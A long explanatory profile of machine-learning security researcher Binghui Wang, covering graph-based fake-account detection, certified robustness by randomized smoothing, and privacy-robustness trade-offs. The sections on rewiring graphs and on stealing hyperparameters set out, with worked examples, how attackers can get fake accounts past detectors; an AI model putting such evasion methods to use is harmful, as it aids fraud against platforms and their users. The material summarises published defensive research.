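# Binghui Wang: career and research in machine learning security

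## Career, collaborators and honours

Binghui Wang is an assistant professor of computer science at Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. He works on machine learning security, studying how attackers can make a trained model give wrong answers or leak its training data, and how defenders can prove that an attack will fail. Much of his research concerns graph data, such as social networks. He received his doctorate from Iowa State University in 2019 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Duke University before moving to Chicago in 2021.

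### The vocabulary, with a fake-account detector as the example

A social network looking for fake accounts can represent its data as a *graph*, a set of nodes (the accounts) joined by edges (who follows whom). Nodes often have features as well, in this case the details in each user's profile. Li and Wang (2025) use this example in *AGNNCert* to show what an attacker can do. The people behind the fake accounts can edit their profiles, change their connections, and open new accounts with new connections.

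A *graph neural network* (GNN) is a neural network that classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In one common design, the graph convolutional network, a single round looks like this:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(k)} \cdot \mathrm{Mean}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}\}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the list of numbers that describes account $v$ after round $k$, and $N(v)$ is the set of accounts linked to $v$. In each round, the network averages the descriptions of the account and its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights $W^{(k)}$, and replaces any negative number with zero (the ReLU step). The first round starts from the profile features. After $K$ rounds, an account's description depends on everything within $K$ links of it, and a last step uses that description to label the account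 fake or genuine. An attacker may therefore be able to change an account's label by altering only a friend of a friend.

An *evasion attack* changes the input to an already trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a fake account might follow a few hundred ordinary users to resemble them. A *poisoning attack* changes the data a model learns from or looks up, so that its later answers are wrong. An attacker might, for instance, add fake accounts labelled "genuine" to the training data. In a *backdoor attack*, the model behaves normally except when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. If the trigger is a ring of four accounts that all follow one another, a fake-account detector still catches other fakes but accepts any account in such a ring as genuine.

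Many defences seem to work in tests, but Li and Wang point out that stronger attacks later broke the heuristic ones for GNNs. *Certified robustness* is the alternative, a mathematical guarantee that a prediction stays the same under every attack up to a stated size. The *certified perturbation size* is the largest number of changes for which the guarantee on a given prediction holds. Li and Wang count each edge or node that the attacker adds or removes as one change, and they count each node whose features the attacker rewrites the same way. If the prediction for one account has a certified perturbation size of 10, no combination of up to ten such changes can flip it, but eleven might.

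*Certified accuracy* is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that covers a given attack size. If a detector classifies 85 of 100 test accounts correctly, and 60 of those 85 have a certified perturbation size of 10 or more, its certified accuracy at size 10 is 60%.

*Randomized smoothing* is one way to obtain such a guarantee. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. For the detector, this could mean classifying an account in thousands of copies of the network, each with links added and deleted at random, and returning the most common verdict. The guarantee is probabilistic because the defender estimates from a sample how often each answer would occur.

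The last term is *federated learning*, in which several parties train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Three social networks could build a detector together without sharing their users' data, but they would have to trust one another, since a dishonest partner can poison the shared model.

### From Iowa State to Chicago

Wang's doctoral adviser was Neil Zhenqiang Gong. The alumni list of Gong's research group, on Duke University's website, lists Wang's 2019 doctorate and his dissertation, "Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification". Collective classification means labelling the nodes of a graph, such as accounts, jointly, so that each node's label depends on its neighbours' labels. At Iowa State he worked on using this method to detect fake accounts, and on ways to defeat such detectors.

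His co-authors in these years were largely from Gong's circle. The reference list of *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) includes five papers with Wang as first author, all co-authored by Gong. Jinyuan Jia and Le Zhang each co-authored two of them, and Hao Fu one. Jia, also a doctoral student of Gong's, has collaborated with Wang ever since. Xiaoyu Cao, another student in the group, also wrote with Wang. Jia and Cao finished in 2022; Jia is now at Pennsylvania State University, and Cao went to Meta.

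The university writer Casey Moffitt reports in *Computer Science Adds Expertise to Faculty* that Wang's doctorate was in computer engineering and that he worked in San Francisco as a research intern at JD, the Chinese online retailer. An online profile dates his subsequent postdoctoral post at Duke from August 2019 to July 2021 and connects it with Gong and Yiran Chen, a professor of computer engineering at Duke. Those dates fit his doctorate in 2019 and his start in Chicago in the academic year 2021–22, which are better documented.

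Gong had also moved from Iowa State to Duke, though the date is harder to establish. The alumni list has "Iowa State University" beside Wang's name but no similar note beside Jia's or Cao's, which puts the move no later than 2022. If Wang worked with him at Duke, he did so before the summer of 2021.

At Duke, Wang wrote papers on proving robustness by adding random noise, and began to publish with Chen, Ang Li and Hai Li, also a professor there. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites two papers he wrote with all three and Meng Pang, who continued to work with him.

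Illinois Tech hired Wang in 2021 along with Nik Sultana, a specialist in distributed systems and programmable networks. Moffitt lists Wang's interests at the time as data-driven security and privacy, trustworthy machine learning, big data, and machine learning. Wang was still an assistant professor at Illinois Tech in spring 2026.

Yuan Hong, then an assistant professor at Illinois Tech, became a regular co-author of Wang's and remained one after moving to the University of Connecticut. Wang's students now lead many of his papers. Jiate Li and Wang developed AGNNCert, a method of proving robustness by voting. Binghui Zhang and Sayedeh Leila Noorbakhsh are listed first on a paper that combines robustness with privacy, written with Hong, Wang and Yun Dong of the Milwaukee School of Engineering. Yuxin Yang, a doctoral student at both Jilin University and Illinois Tech, worked with Wang on attacks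 against federated learning.

### Honours and grants

Wang's best-documented research prize came from the 2024 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), one of the main academic meetings on computer security. According to Moffitt, in *Developing Innovative Elixir for Graph Data Poisoning*, Wang won a best paper award in the track on artificial intelligence security and privacy with Yang, Qiang Li of Jilin University, Jia and Hong. Their paper, "Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses", presents a new backdoor attack and a provable defence against it. Wang told Moffitt that the hardest part was creating a defence that would also hold against unknown future attacks that can alter graph data in any way. He said the team drew on more than five years of work on provable defences.

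In the same year, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American public funder of basic research in computing, gave Wang a CAREER award, its long-term grant for junior faculty. Moffitt describes the project in *Tackling Machine Learning Vulnerabilities with NSF CAREER Award*, an announcement that was on Illinois Tech's news pages by 30 June 2024. The grant's number is uncertain. Moffitt gives it as 2230757, but a December 2024 paper from Wang's group acknowledges eight NSF grants, none with that number, and does not identify any of them as the CAREER award.

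The Chicago Section of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) chose Wang for its 2025 Distinguished Junior R&D Award and presented its awards at a dinner on 24 March 2026. The award goes to an IEEE member with fewer than ten years of experience who has made significant progress in research and development. Wang says it has one recipient a year. Illinois Tech reports that the committee cited the impact of his research on AI security and trustworthy machine learning, and that it also noticed his 114 published papers and the CAREER award.

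The record is thinner for earlier honours. The online profile that dates his time at Duke also credits him with:

- an honourable mention at the 2019 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS);
- a best paper award at a workshop of the 2020 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR);
- a research award from Amazon in 2020;
- a research award from Cisco in 2022;
- a grant in 2023 from the NSF's CRII programme, which supports researchers at the start of their careers.

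Wang and his co-authors thank Cisco for its award in the December 2024 paper, which supports the profile's account. For the other honours, this report relies on the profile, not on announcements by the bodies that gave them.

### The CAREER project

The project starts from a distinction between security and privacy. A security attack corrupts a model's results. In Moffitt's example, attackers feed bogus data to an email spam filter so that messages carrying malware get through. A privacy attack extracts information about the data used to build the model, without changing its results. An attacker who sends a model many requests and studies its answers may be able to reconstruct that data, which for a medical model could include patients' details.

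Existing defences, in Moffitt's account, often fail where confidentiality requirements are strict, or else they make the model perform worse. Many also address one type of attack and cope badly with several at once. Wang's plan has three parts, which the proposal calls thrusts:

1. The first deals with privacy attacks: membership inference (was this person's record in the training data?), property inference (what was true of the training data as a whole, such as the share of women in it?) and data reconstruction.
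2. The second deals with evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks.
3. The third extends both sets of methods to further kinds of attack, data and learning.

Information theory connects the parts, mainly through mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $b$ reduces uncertainty about $a$. If $H(u)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about a private fact $u$, and $H(u|z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after an attacker sees $z$, then $I(u;z) = H(u) - H(u|z)$. This is zero when $z$ reveals nothing about $u$. A designer can write privacy, usefulness and robustness as amounts of mutual information, and then train one system for all three.

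Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, show how this works in practice. They train an encoder, a neural network that turns raw data $x$ (a photograph, say) into a list of numbers $z$, its representation. Other people then build their own models on $z$ without ever receiving $x$. The encoder has three goals:

- *Privacy.* Make $I(z;u)$ small, so that $z$ contains little about the private attribute $u$, for example a person's gender.
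- *Usefulness.* Make $I(x;z|u)$ large, so that $z$ keeps as much as possible of everything else in $x$. The designer does not need to know what later users will do with it.
- *Robustness.* Find the small alteration $x'$ of the input that does most damage to this information, and make what survives as large as possible.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for data such as photographs, so Zhang and colleagues approximate them with additional neural networks. For privacy, one network learns to guess $u$ from $z$ while the encoder learns to make that guess fail. For robustness, they alter the inputs with a standard attack during training and train the encoder on the altered versions. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of privacy and robustness, respectively, and the remaining weight goes to usefulness.

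Their largest test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to detect grey hair, and the private attribute was gender, which an attacker could guess correctly half the time by chance.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy under evasion attack | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 88% | 84% | 75% |
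| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 79% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 81% | 71% | 57% |

Bringing the attacker close to chance lowered accuracy by ten points on the task and by sixteen under attack. The rows do not isolate the effect of privacy, though, because the weights on robustness and usefulness shrink as $\alpha$ grows. Zhang and colleagues also tried combining an existing robustness method with an existing privacy method. Their own system was only slightly better. At the same accuracy under attack, 79%, the attacker guessed gender correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the combination.

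They argue that the conflict is inherent, with a theorem that any classifier built on $z$ has an error rate of at least

$$\Delta - 2R\,C_L \cdot \mathrm{Adv}$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in how common the positive label is between the two private groups, and $\mathrm{Adv}$ measures the attacker's success, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. $R$ bounds the size of the representation, and $C_L$ bounds how sharply the classifier reacts to changes in it. The bound is too strong as a claim about the overall error rate. If 20% of the accounts from one country are fake and none from another, with equal numbers from each, $\Delta$ is 0.2. If $z$ contains no information, $\mathrm{Adv}$ is 0, yet a classifier that calls every account genuine is wrong on only 10% of them. The bound does hold for the sum of the two groups' error rates, so hiding the private fact still reduces accuracy when the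 answer is correlated with it.

A second theorem caps the accuracy of any attacker who tries to infer $u$ at $1 - H(u|z)/(2\log_2(6/H(u|z)))$. The cap is loose. When $u$ is an even split and $z$ contains no information about it, $H(u|z)$ is one bit and the formula gives about 81%, although no attacker could beat 50%. The robustness figures come from tests against particular attacks and are not certified for any perturbation size.

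Wang aims for more than good test results. He told Moffitt that the project's ultimate goal is to make present and future machine learning methods, including those that industry has deployed, "robust against the worst-case security and privacy attacks". He wants the resulting framework to be practical and accurate, and to guarantee both robustness and privacy. When Illinois Tech announced the IEEE award in 2026, he described his current research similarly, as work on "provably secure and trustworthy AI systems", with more stress on large-scale models and real-world use. He named the risks of backdoor attacks, data leakage and unreliable model behaviour, and said he hoped to connect rigorous guarantees with systems that people can deploy and trust in critical applications.

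## Iowa State: detecting fake accounts with graphs, and defeating the detectors

The fake-account detectors from Wang's doctoral years rely on the pattern of connections in a social network. Researchers call fake accounts *Sybils*, and usually include spammers' accounts and hijacked genuine accounts in the term.

The owner of a group of fakes can write any profile and link the fakes to each other in any pattern. Links to genuine users are harder to get, because a genuine user has to agree to them. Fakes should therefore link mostly to other fakes, and genuine users to genuine users. This tendency is called *homophily*, and the detectors described here depend on it. Its strength varies between networks. *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which a graph-based detector found many fakes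 on the Spanish network Tuenti, but the Chinese network RenRen had too little homophily for such methods to work well.

### How scores spread

Collective classification turns homophily into a procedure:

1. Staff label a few accounts as fake or genuine.
2. Each account gets a starting score, which is positive for a known fake, negative for a known genuine account and 0 for everyone else.
3. The detector recalculates each account's score as its starting score plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' current scores. It repeats this for the whole network until the scores settle.
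4. It flags every account whose final score is above 0.

SybilSCAR, which Wang presented at the INFOCOM networking conference in 2017 and extended in the 2018 paper, uses this rule in step 3:

$$\hat p_u = \hat q_u + 2\sum_{v\in\Gamma(u)} \hat w_{vu}\,\hat p_v$$

Here $\hat q_u$ is the starting score of account $u$, $\hat p_u$ is its current score, and $\Gamma(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. A score is the estimated probability that the account is fake, minus 0.5, so +0.4 means 90% and 0 means the account is equally likely to be fake or real. $\hat w_{vu}$ is the probability that $u$ and its neighbour $v$ share a label, minus 0.5. The score of $v$ is multiplied by $2\hat w_{vu}$, the effective weight of the edge.

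Take an unlabelled account that starts at 0 and has two neighbours, with scores of +0.4 and −0.1. If both edges have an effective weight of 0.5, its new score is

$$0 + 0.5\times 0.4 + 0.5\times(-0.1) = +0.15$$

That is a 65% chance of being fake, so the detector flags the account. This calculation holds the neighbours' scores fixed, but in a real run they would change too. The weight of 0.5 is also far larger than the effective weights Wang and colleagues used, which were between 0.02 and 0.08. With 0.5 on every edge, the scores on a real social network would grow without limit. A smaller weight shrinks the +0.15 but leaves it positive.

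SybilSCAR grew out of a comparison between two older families of detector. In *random-walk* methods, each account passes its score to its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights and adds up the scores it receives. These methods are fast and their scores converge, but most could learn from known fakes or from known genuine accounts, not both, and wrong labels easily made them less accurate. Methods based on *loopy belief propagation* multiply the evidence from the neighbours instead. They use both kinds of label and tolerate errors, but they must store a message for each direction of every edge, and on a graph with loops the scores may oscillate forever.

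Wang and colleagues showed that both families repeatedly apply a "local rule" to every account, combining prior knowledge about the account with the influence of its neighbours, but use different formulas to do so. They then designed a rule with the advantages of both. They defined a neighbour's influence as the probability that $u$ is fake given that neighbour alone, and multiplied the influences as belief propagation does. Finally, they replaced the product with a sum, using the approximation $\ln(1+x)\approx x$ for small $x$. This gave the linear rule above, which doesn't require storing messages and converges if the weights are small enough.

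They tested SybilSCAR on a Twitter graph of 41.7 million accounts and 1.2 billion edges. They measured AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. SybilSCAR reached 0.80, against 0.76 for SybilBelief, a belief-propagation method, and 0.37 for SybilRank, a random-walk method. Of the 10,000 accounts that SybilSCAR ranked as most suspicious, 95.8% were fake, compared with 77.5% for SybilBelief. SybilSCAR was also about ten times as fast as SybilBelief.

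These figures depend on a training set with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts. With a plain random sample of users instead, every method did worse than guessing. The labels are also questionable. Wang and colleagues treated accounts as fake if Twitter had suspended them and as genuine if they were still active. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) criticises this kind of labelling because a sophisticated fake can stay active for a long time. The test therefore partly measures agreement with Twitter's detection.

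Wang and colleagues also proved a bound on how many fakes can rank as less suspicious than some genuine account. The bound is proportional to $g\log|V|/d(S)$, where $g$ is the number of edges between fakes and genuine accounts, $|V|$ is the number of accounts, and $d(S)$ is the average number of links per fake. The proof covers a simplified variant of SybilSCAR, not the version that performed best, and assumes that the attacker places these edges at random.

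### Learning the weights

The best version of SybilSCAR gave every edge the same weight. This is a poor fit for Twitter, where the average fake account in the test had about 180 edges to genuine accounts. In *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2018) learn a separate weight for each edge while the scores spread. They presented the paper at NDSS in February 2019, and Wang's dissertation has almost the same title. All three listed Duke as their affiliation, so Gong's group had apparently moved there before Wang completed his Iowa State doctorate.

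In their method an edge can have a negative weight, in which case the neighbour's score counts in reverse. The weights $W$ should minimise

$$\frac12\sum_{l\in L}(p_l-y_l)^2-\lambda\sum_{(u,v)\in E}p_u\,p_v\,w_{uv}$$

The first sum measures the gap between the scores of the labelled accounts $L$ and their true labels $y_l$, which are +1 for a fake account and −1 for a genuine one. The second sum rewards consistency, because a larger weight lowers the total when two neighbours' scores have the same sign ($p_u p_v$ is positive), and a smaller weight lowers it when the signs differ. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums.

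Solving this directly isn't feasible on a large network, because each weight affects every final score. Wang and colleagues instead alternate between spreading the scores for one round and adjusting the weights once using the current scores, for at most 15 rounds.

In the example, the account at +0.15 agrees with its neighbour at +0.4 and disagrees with the one at −0.1. With the settings used for Twitter, the consistency term would raise the first neighbour's weight by 0.006 and lower the second's by 0.0015. The first weight is already at the method's maximum of 0.5, so the only change would be that the disagreeing neighbour counts for slightly less. The real weights start much lower, at around 0.014 on Twitter, so changes of this size matter more there.

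The tests covered four networks and three tasks. Of the six earlier methods, four used random walks and two used belief propagation. The table gives AUCs for the versions that ignore edge direction.

| Network | Task | Size | Best earlier method | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Find fake accounts | 41.7 million accounts | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Sina Weibo | Find fake accounts | 3.5 million accounts | 0.68 | 0.77 |
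| Yelp | Find fake reviews | 520,000 users, reviews and restaurants | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Google+ | Infer cities lived in | 5.7 million accounts | 0.66 | 0.72 |

About half the gain on Twitter came from the consistency term, since the AUC was 0.69 without it. Two of the earlier methods also learned weights, but they fixed them before spreading the scores, and neither beat a constant weight. A version that accounts for who follows whom did better still, with an AUC of 0.78 on Twitter and 0.85 on Weibo. The Twitter figures are not comparable with SybilSCAR's 0.80 because here the researchers kept an undirected edge only if two accounts followed each other, while the earlier test needed a follow in just one direction.

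The Weibo test offers better evidence than the Twitter labels. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts that their method ranked as most suspicious and inspected the pages by hand. They judged 94.9% to be Sybils, and more than half of the sample were spammers and hijacked accounts that Weibo had not suspended. An earlier detector by Wang, Gong and Fu had scored 92.0% in a similar check. Learning the weights made detection two to three times slower, though the full Twitter graph still took under three hours.

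None of these tests included fake accounts whose owners were trying to evade this particular detector. Wang and colleagues left that case for future work.

### Rewiring the graph

Wang and Gong (2019) addressed it at CCS the same year in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*. In their evasion attack, the attacker owns some fake accounts, picks targets among them, and adds or deletes edges until the detector classifies the targets as genuine. The detector uses the linear rule with one weight for all edges. Wang and Gong write the rule without the factor 2, so their weight is the effective weight, which can be at most 0.5.

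Suppose the flagged account gains two edges to accounts that score −0.3. With the other scores again held fixed, its new score is

$$0.5\times(0.4-0.1-0.3-0.3) = -0.15$$

and it passes. At the weight of 0.01 that Wang and Gong used in their experiments, the score would go from +0.003 to −0.003, with the same verdicts. Cutting the edge to the neighbour at +0.4 would also work, with one change instead of two, and would leave the account at −0.05.

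Which option is better depends on the cost assigned to each change. Wang and Gong tried three cost schemes. In one, every change costs 1, and in another, the cost is random, between 1 and 10. In the most realistic scheme, changing an edge between two fake accounts costs 1, changing an edge between a fake account and a genuine account the attacker has hijacked costs 10, and changing an edge between a fake account and any other genuine account costs 100. Under this scheme, cutting the edge to the +0.4 neighbour costs 1 if that neighbour is also fake. Adding the two new edges costs 20 if they lead to hijacked accounts and 200 if they lead to other genuine accounts. Wang and Gong stress that these costs only simulate different situations.

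Formally, $B_{uv}=1$ means that the attacker changes the connection between $u$ and $v$, deleting the edge if there is one and adding it if there is not. With $C_{uv}$ as the cost, the attacker solves

$$\min_B \sum_{u<v} B_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_u<0 \text{ for every target } u,\qquad \sum_v B_{uv}\le K$$

where $K$ limits the changes per account, to 20 in most tests. An exact solution is out of reach, since a network of 21 million accounts has more than 200 trillion pairs. Wang and Gong made the problem easier in four ways:

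- They considered only edges that touch a target.
- They let each $B_{uv}$ take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, then rounded, keeping at most $K$ changes per target.
- They replaced the requirement that every target pass with a penalty, adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the targets' scores to the cost.
- They alternated between spreading the scores and improving the changes, as in the weight-learning method, so that they never had to work with final scores.

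The gradient of the new objective shows which changes improve it. Adding an edge to account $v$ improves the objective when $p_v < -C_{uv}/(\lambda w)$, where $w$ is the edge weight. With equal costs and the settings in the experiments, the threshold is −0.1, so the accounts at −0.3 in the example are below it. Deleting an edge improves the objective when the neighbour scores above +0.1.

For the main test, Wang and Gong chose 100 connected fake accounts that the detector had caught. The table shows the share of these accounts that the detector missed after the attack. The "simple rule" is a cruder attack that cuts links to other fake accounts, then uses any remaining changes to add links to random genuine accounts.

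| Graph | Random changes | Simple rule | Attack, equal costs | Attack, costs of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2% | 43% | 94% | 68% |
| Enron (email) | 3% | 76% | 100% | 92% |
| Epinions (reviewers) | 2% | 63% | 99% | 88% |
| Twitter | 2% | 43% | 88% | 85% |

Only the Twitter graph contains actual fake accounts. In the others, a copy of the genuine network represents them. The attack was least effective on Twitter when every change was assigned the same cost, and on Facebook when changes had costs of 1, 10 or 100. Wang and Gong attribute the Facebook result to the graph's density, since its users have 44 links on average and 20 changes therefore matter less. The attack also raised the share of genuine Facebook accounts that the detector wrongly flagged from 1% to about 10%.

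These results assume an attacker who knows the detector's settings, the labelled accounts and the whole graph. Wang and Gong also tested attackers who lacked each kind of knowledge, separately and together. On Epinions, an attacker who could see only 20% of the genuine accounts did almost as well as one who saw them all. An attacker who guessed an edge weight of 0.5 when the true value was 0.01 still got 88% of the targets past the detector.

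The attack also worked on detectors it was not designed for. On Facebook, the method with learned weights missed 93% of the targets, so Wang's more accurate detector was no safer than the simple one. A graph convolutional network missed 54%. Nettack, an existing attack designed for that kind of network, caused it to miss 64%, but got at most 33% of the targets past any of the collective classification methods.

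Wang and Gong discussed defences but did not test any. One option is to design classifiers that resist changes to the graph, which Wang pursued at Duke with certificates for graph classifiers. Another is to train a second classifier to spot tampered connections, though an attacker who knows about it could try to evade both. The attack leaves a faint trace. A target's new neighbours are often not linked to each other, which lowers the average clustering coefficient, a measure of how many of an account's neighbours are linked to one another. It fell from 0.540 to 0.492 on Facebook, but only from 0.634 to 0.632 on Enron.

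### Recovering a secret setting

Hiding the detector's settings would have done little to stop this attack, and Wang and Gong had already shown that an outsider can calculate some secret settings exactly. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018), a paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, studied the regularisation setting $\lambda$, which controls how heavily training penalises large parameters. Training minimises the model's error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $b+\lambda a=0$, where $b$ is the gradient of the error and $a$ that of the penalty. Anyone with the training data, the algorithm and the trained parameters can compute $a$ and $b$, and then solve for $\lambda$. If the error has slope −6 at a parameter's trained value and the penalty has slope 3, then $\lambda$ is 2. A model with many parameters gives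 many such equations, and least squares combines them into one estimate, $\hat\lambda=-(a^Ta)^{-1}a^Tb$. The attacker in the paper is a customer of a cloud service that charges for the slow search for a good $\lambda$. On Amazon Machine Learning, normal training cost \$1.02. Wang and Gong instead trained on 3% of the data, stole $\lambda$, and retrained on all the data with it, which cost \$0.16 and gave a model whose accuracy differed by less than 1%. Amazon did not reveal the trained parameters, so Wang and Gong first recovered those with an existing attack. Rounding the parameters before release makes the estimate worse, but for LASSO, a common regression method, the error stayed below about 0.1% even with one decimal place.

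### Fraud detection since then

Wang co-wrote two more papers on malicious accounts in 2021, according to the bibliography dblp, including one on catching fakes when they register. By then, the field had begun to move away from fixed rules for spreading scores. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe a progression from such methods to traditional machine learning and then to graph neural networks. Much of the newer work deals with fakes that link mainly to genuine users, the problem that led Wang to learn edge weights. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes detectors in which a language model turns each account into a list of numbers, which a graph neural network then processes.

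*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) presents an attack in which a gang adds new accounts, with invented details and connections, to hide several of its members at once. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that bots run by language models could write like people but could be detected by their connections, because many had few or none. When the researchers trained the bots to form connections as people do, both text-based and graph-based detectors became much less accurate.

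## Duke: proving robustness by adding random noise

Methods in machine learning security often do well in tests until somebody designs an attack for them, as Wang did for fake-account detectors. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) note that attackers soon adapted to many of the defences proposed for image classifiers and broke them. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) expected the same to happen to defences against backdoors. They cite Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. Other researchers had defeated it by varying the trigger's size, shape and position.

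Researchers turned to certificates to end this contest, because a certificate holds against any attack within its stated size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Early certification methods did not scale to large neural networks or worked only for particular designs. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because the defender needs only its answers. Cao and Gong proposed it in 2017 as a practical defence without a proof, and by 2019 other researchers had proved guarantees for images. Wang and his colleagues at Duke extended these guarantees to graphs, lists of likely labels and training data.

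### Smoothing a graph

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia, Cao and Gong write the structure of a graph as a list $s$ of ones and zeros, with one entry for each pair of nodes that the attacker could link or unlink. In each random copy, an entry keeps its value with probability $\beta$ and flips with probability $1-\beta$, so edges disappear and new ones appear. The defender runs an ordinary GNN, the *base classifier* $f$, on every copy (10,000 by default), and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer:

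$$g(s)=\arg\max_c \Pr\left(f(s\oplus\epsilon)=c\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the random list of flips and $\oplus$ applies them to $s$.

The certificate depends on the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a random copy. The defender can't know this probability exactly but can calculate a lower bound, $\underline{p_A}$, from the sample. If the classifier labels an account "fake" in 9,100 of 10,000 copies of a social network, the bound is about 0.90 at the 99.9% confidence level that Wang and his co-authors used.

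Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, the only labels are "fake" and "genuine", and "fake" has a probability of at least 0.9. The attacker adds one edge between the account and a genuine user. Before the attack, this pair was unlinked in 80% of the random copies and linked in 20%. After the attack, it is linked in 80% and unlinked in 20%. The shares for every other pair stay the same.

The defender knows that the base classifier labels at least 90% of the copies "fake", but not which ones. In the worst case, they are the ones that the attack makes rarest. They then include all the copies in which the pair is unlinked, whose share falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The other 0.1 must come from copies in which the pair is linked. Those become four times as common, so the 0.1 grows to 0.4. Even in this worst case, "fake" still wins with 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the copies, so the defender can certify the prediction against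 one change.

With two changes there are three groups of copies, depending on how many of the two altered pairs are in their original state.

| Altered pairs in their original state | Share of copies before the attack | Share after | "Fake" answers before, in the worst case | "Fake" answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
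| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The first group's probability falls from $0.8^2$ to $0.2^2$. The second group's stays the same, because one pair is now more likely to be in its original state by the same factor that the other is less likely. The second group contributes the missing 0.26, so the total is $0.04 + 0.26 = 0.30$. This is below one half, so "genuine" could win, and the certified perturbation size is therefore 1. To certify two changes at this noise level, the defender would need a winning probability above about 0.97.

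The same calculation works for any number of changes $k$. The group of copies with $j$ of the $k$ altered pairs in their original state has a share of $\binom{k}{j}\beta^j(1-\beta)^{k-j}$ before the attack. Swapping $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ gives its share after the attack. The defender fills the groups in order, starting with the one that shrinks most, until the shares before the attack add up to $\underline{p_A}$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two probability distributions apart, guarantees that no other arrangement is worse for the defender. With more than two labels, the defender also fills the groups in the opposite order to find the best case for the strongest rival, then checks that the winner stays ahead.

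Wang and his co-authors proved that this certificate is *tight*, meaning that for any larger number of changes, some base classifier fits the same probability bounds but lets another label tie with or overtake the predicted one. A better guarantee would have to use knowledge about the particular GNN, an approach they left for future work.

### How much the certificates cover

They tested the method on six public datasets. Three are citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), in which the task is to label documents, and the largest has 19,717 of them. The other three are collections of small graphs: 188 chemical compounds (MUTAG), 1,113 proteins (PROTEINS) and 1,500 networks of film actors (IMDB). With 50,000 random copies per prediction, the certified accuracies were:

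| Dataset | Up to 5 changes | Up to 10 changes | Up to 15 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| MUTAG | 45% | 45% | 40% |

The MUTAG figures are weak. The task has two labels, so a program that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time, and no attack on the graph could change its answer. The test set also had only about 19 compounds.

The Cora result needs similar caution. A document in Cora has four links on average. At the default $\beta$ of 0.7, the noise flips 30% of its 2,707 possible links, which gives it about 800 random neighbours. The real links can hardly matter among so many. Wang and his co-authors note that at $\beta=0.5$, the extreme case, the copies contain no information about the original graph. The classifier then relies on the nodes' features alone, so an attacker who changes edges has no effect. With a higher $\beta$, the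 classifier is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its certified accuracy falls faster as the number of changes grows.

In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) objected to flipping all pairs of nodes at the same rate. On a version of Cora with an average of six edges per node, flipping 1% of all pairs adds about 28 random edges per node. Their method adds edges with a much smaller probability than it deletes them, so the noisy copies still resemble the original graph. It also covers changes to the nodes' features.

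Three further limits apply to the graph certificates:

- *They hold only with high probability.* At 99.9% confidence, the sample can still mislead the defender about the winning probability up to one time in a thousand.
- *They need many runs of the model.* Even if all of 10,000 copies agree, the defender can only conclude that the winning probability is above about 99.9%. At $\beta=0.7$ this is enough to certify 14 changes but not 15.
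- *They cover few changes, in one part of the graph.* The attack on fake-account detectors allowed 20 changes per account in most tests. For single nodes, the certificates in these experiments also covered only links that touch the node itself, so an attacker who rewired a friend's connections would fall outside them.

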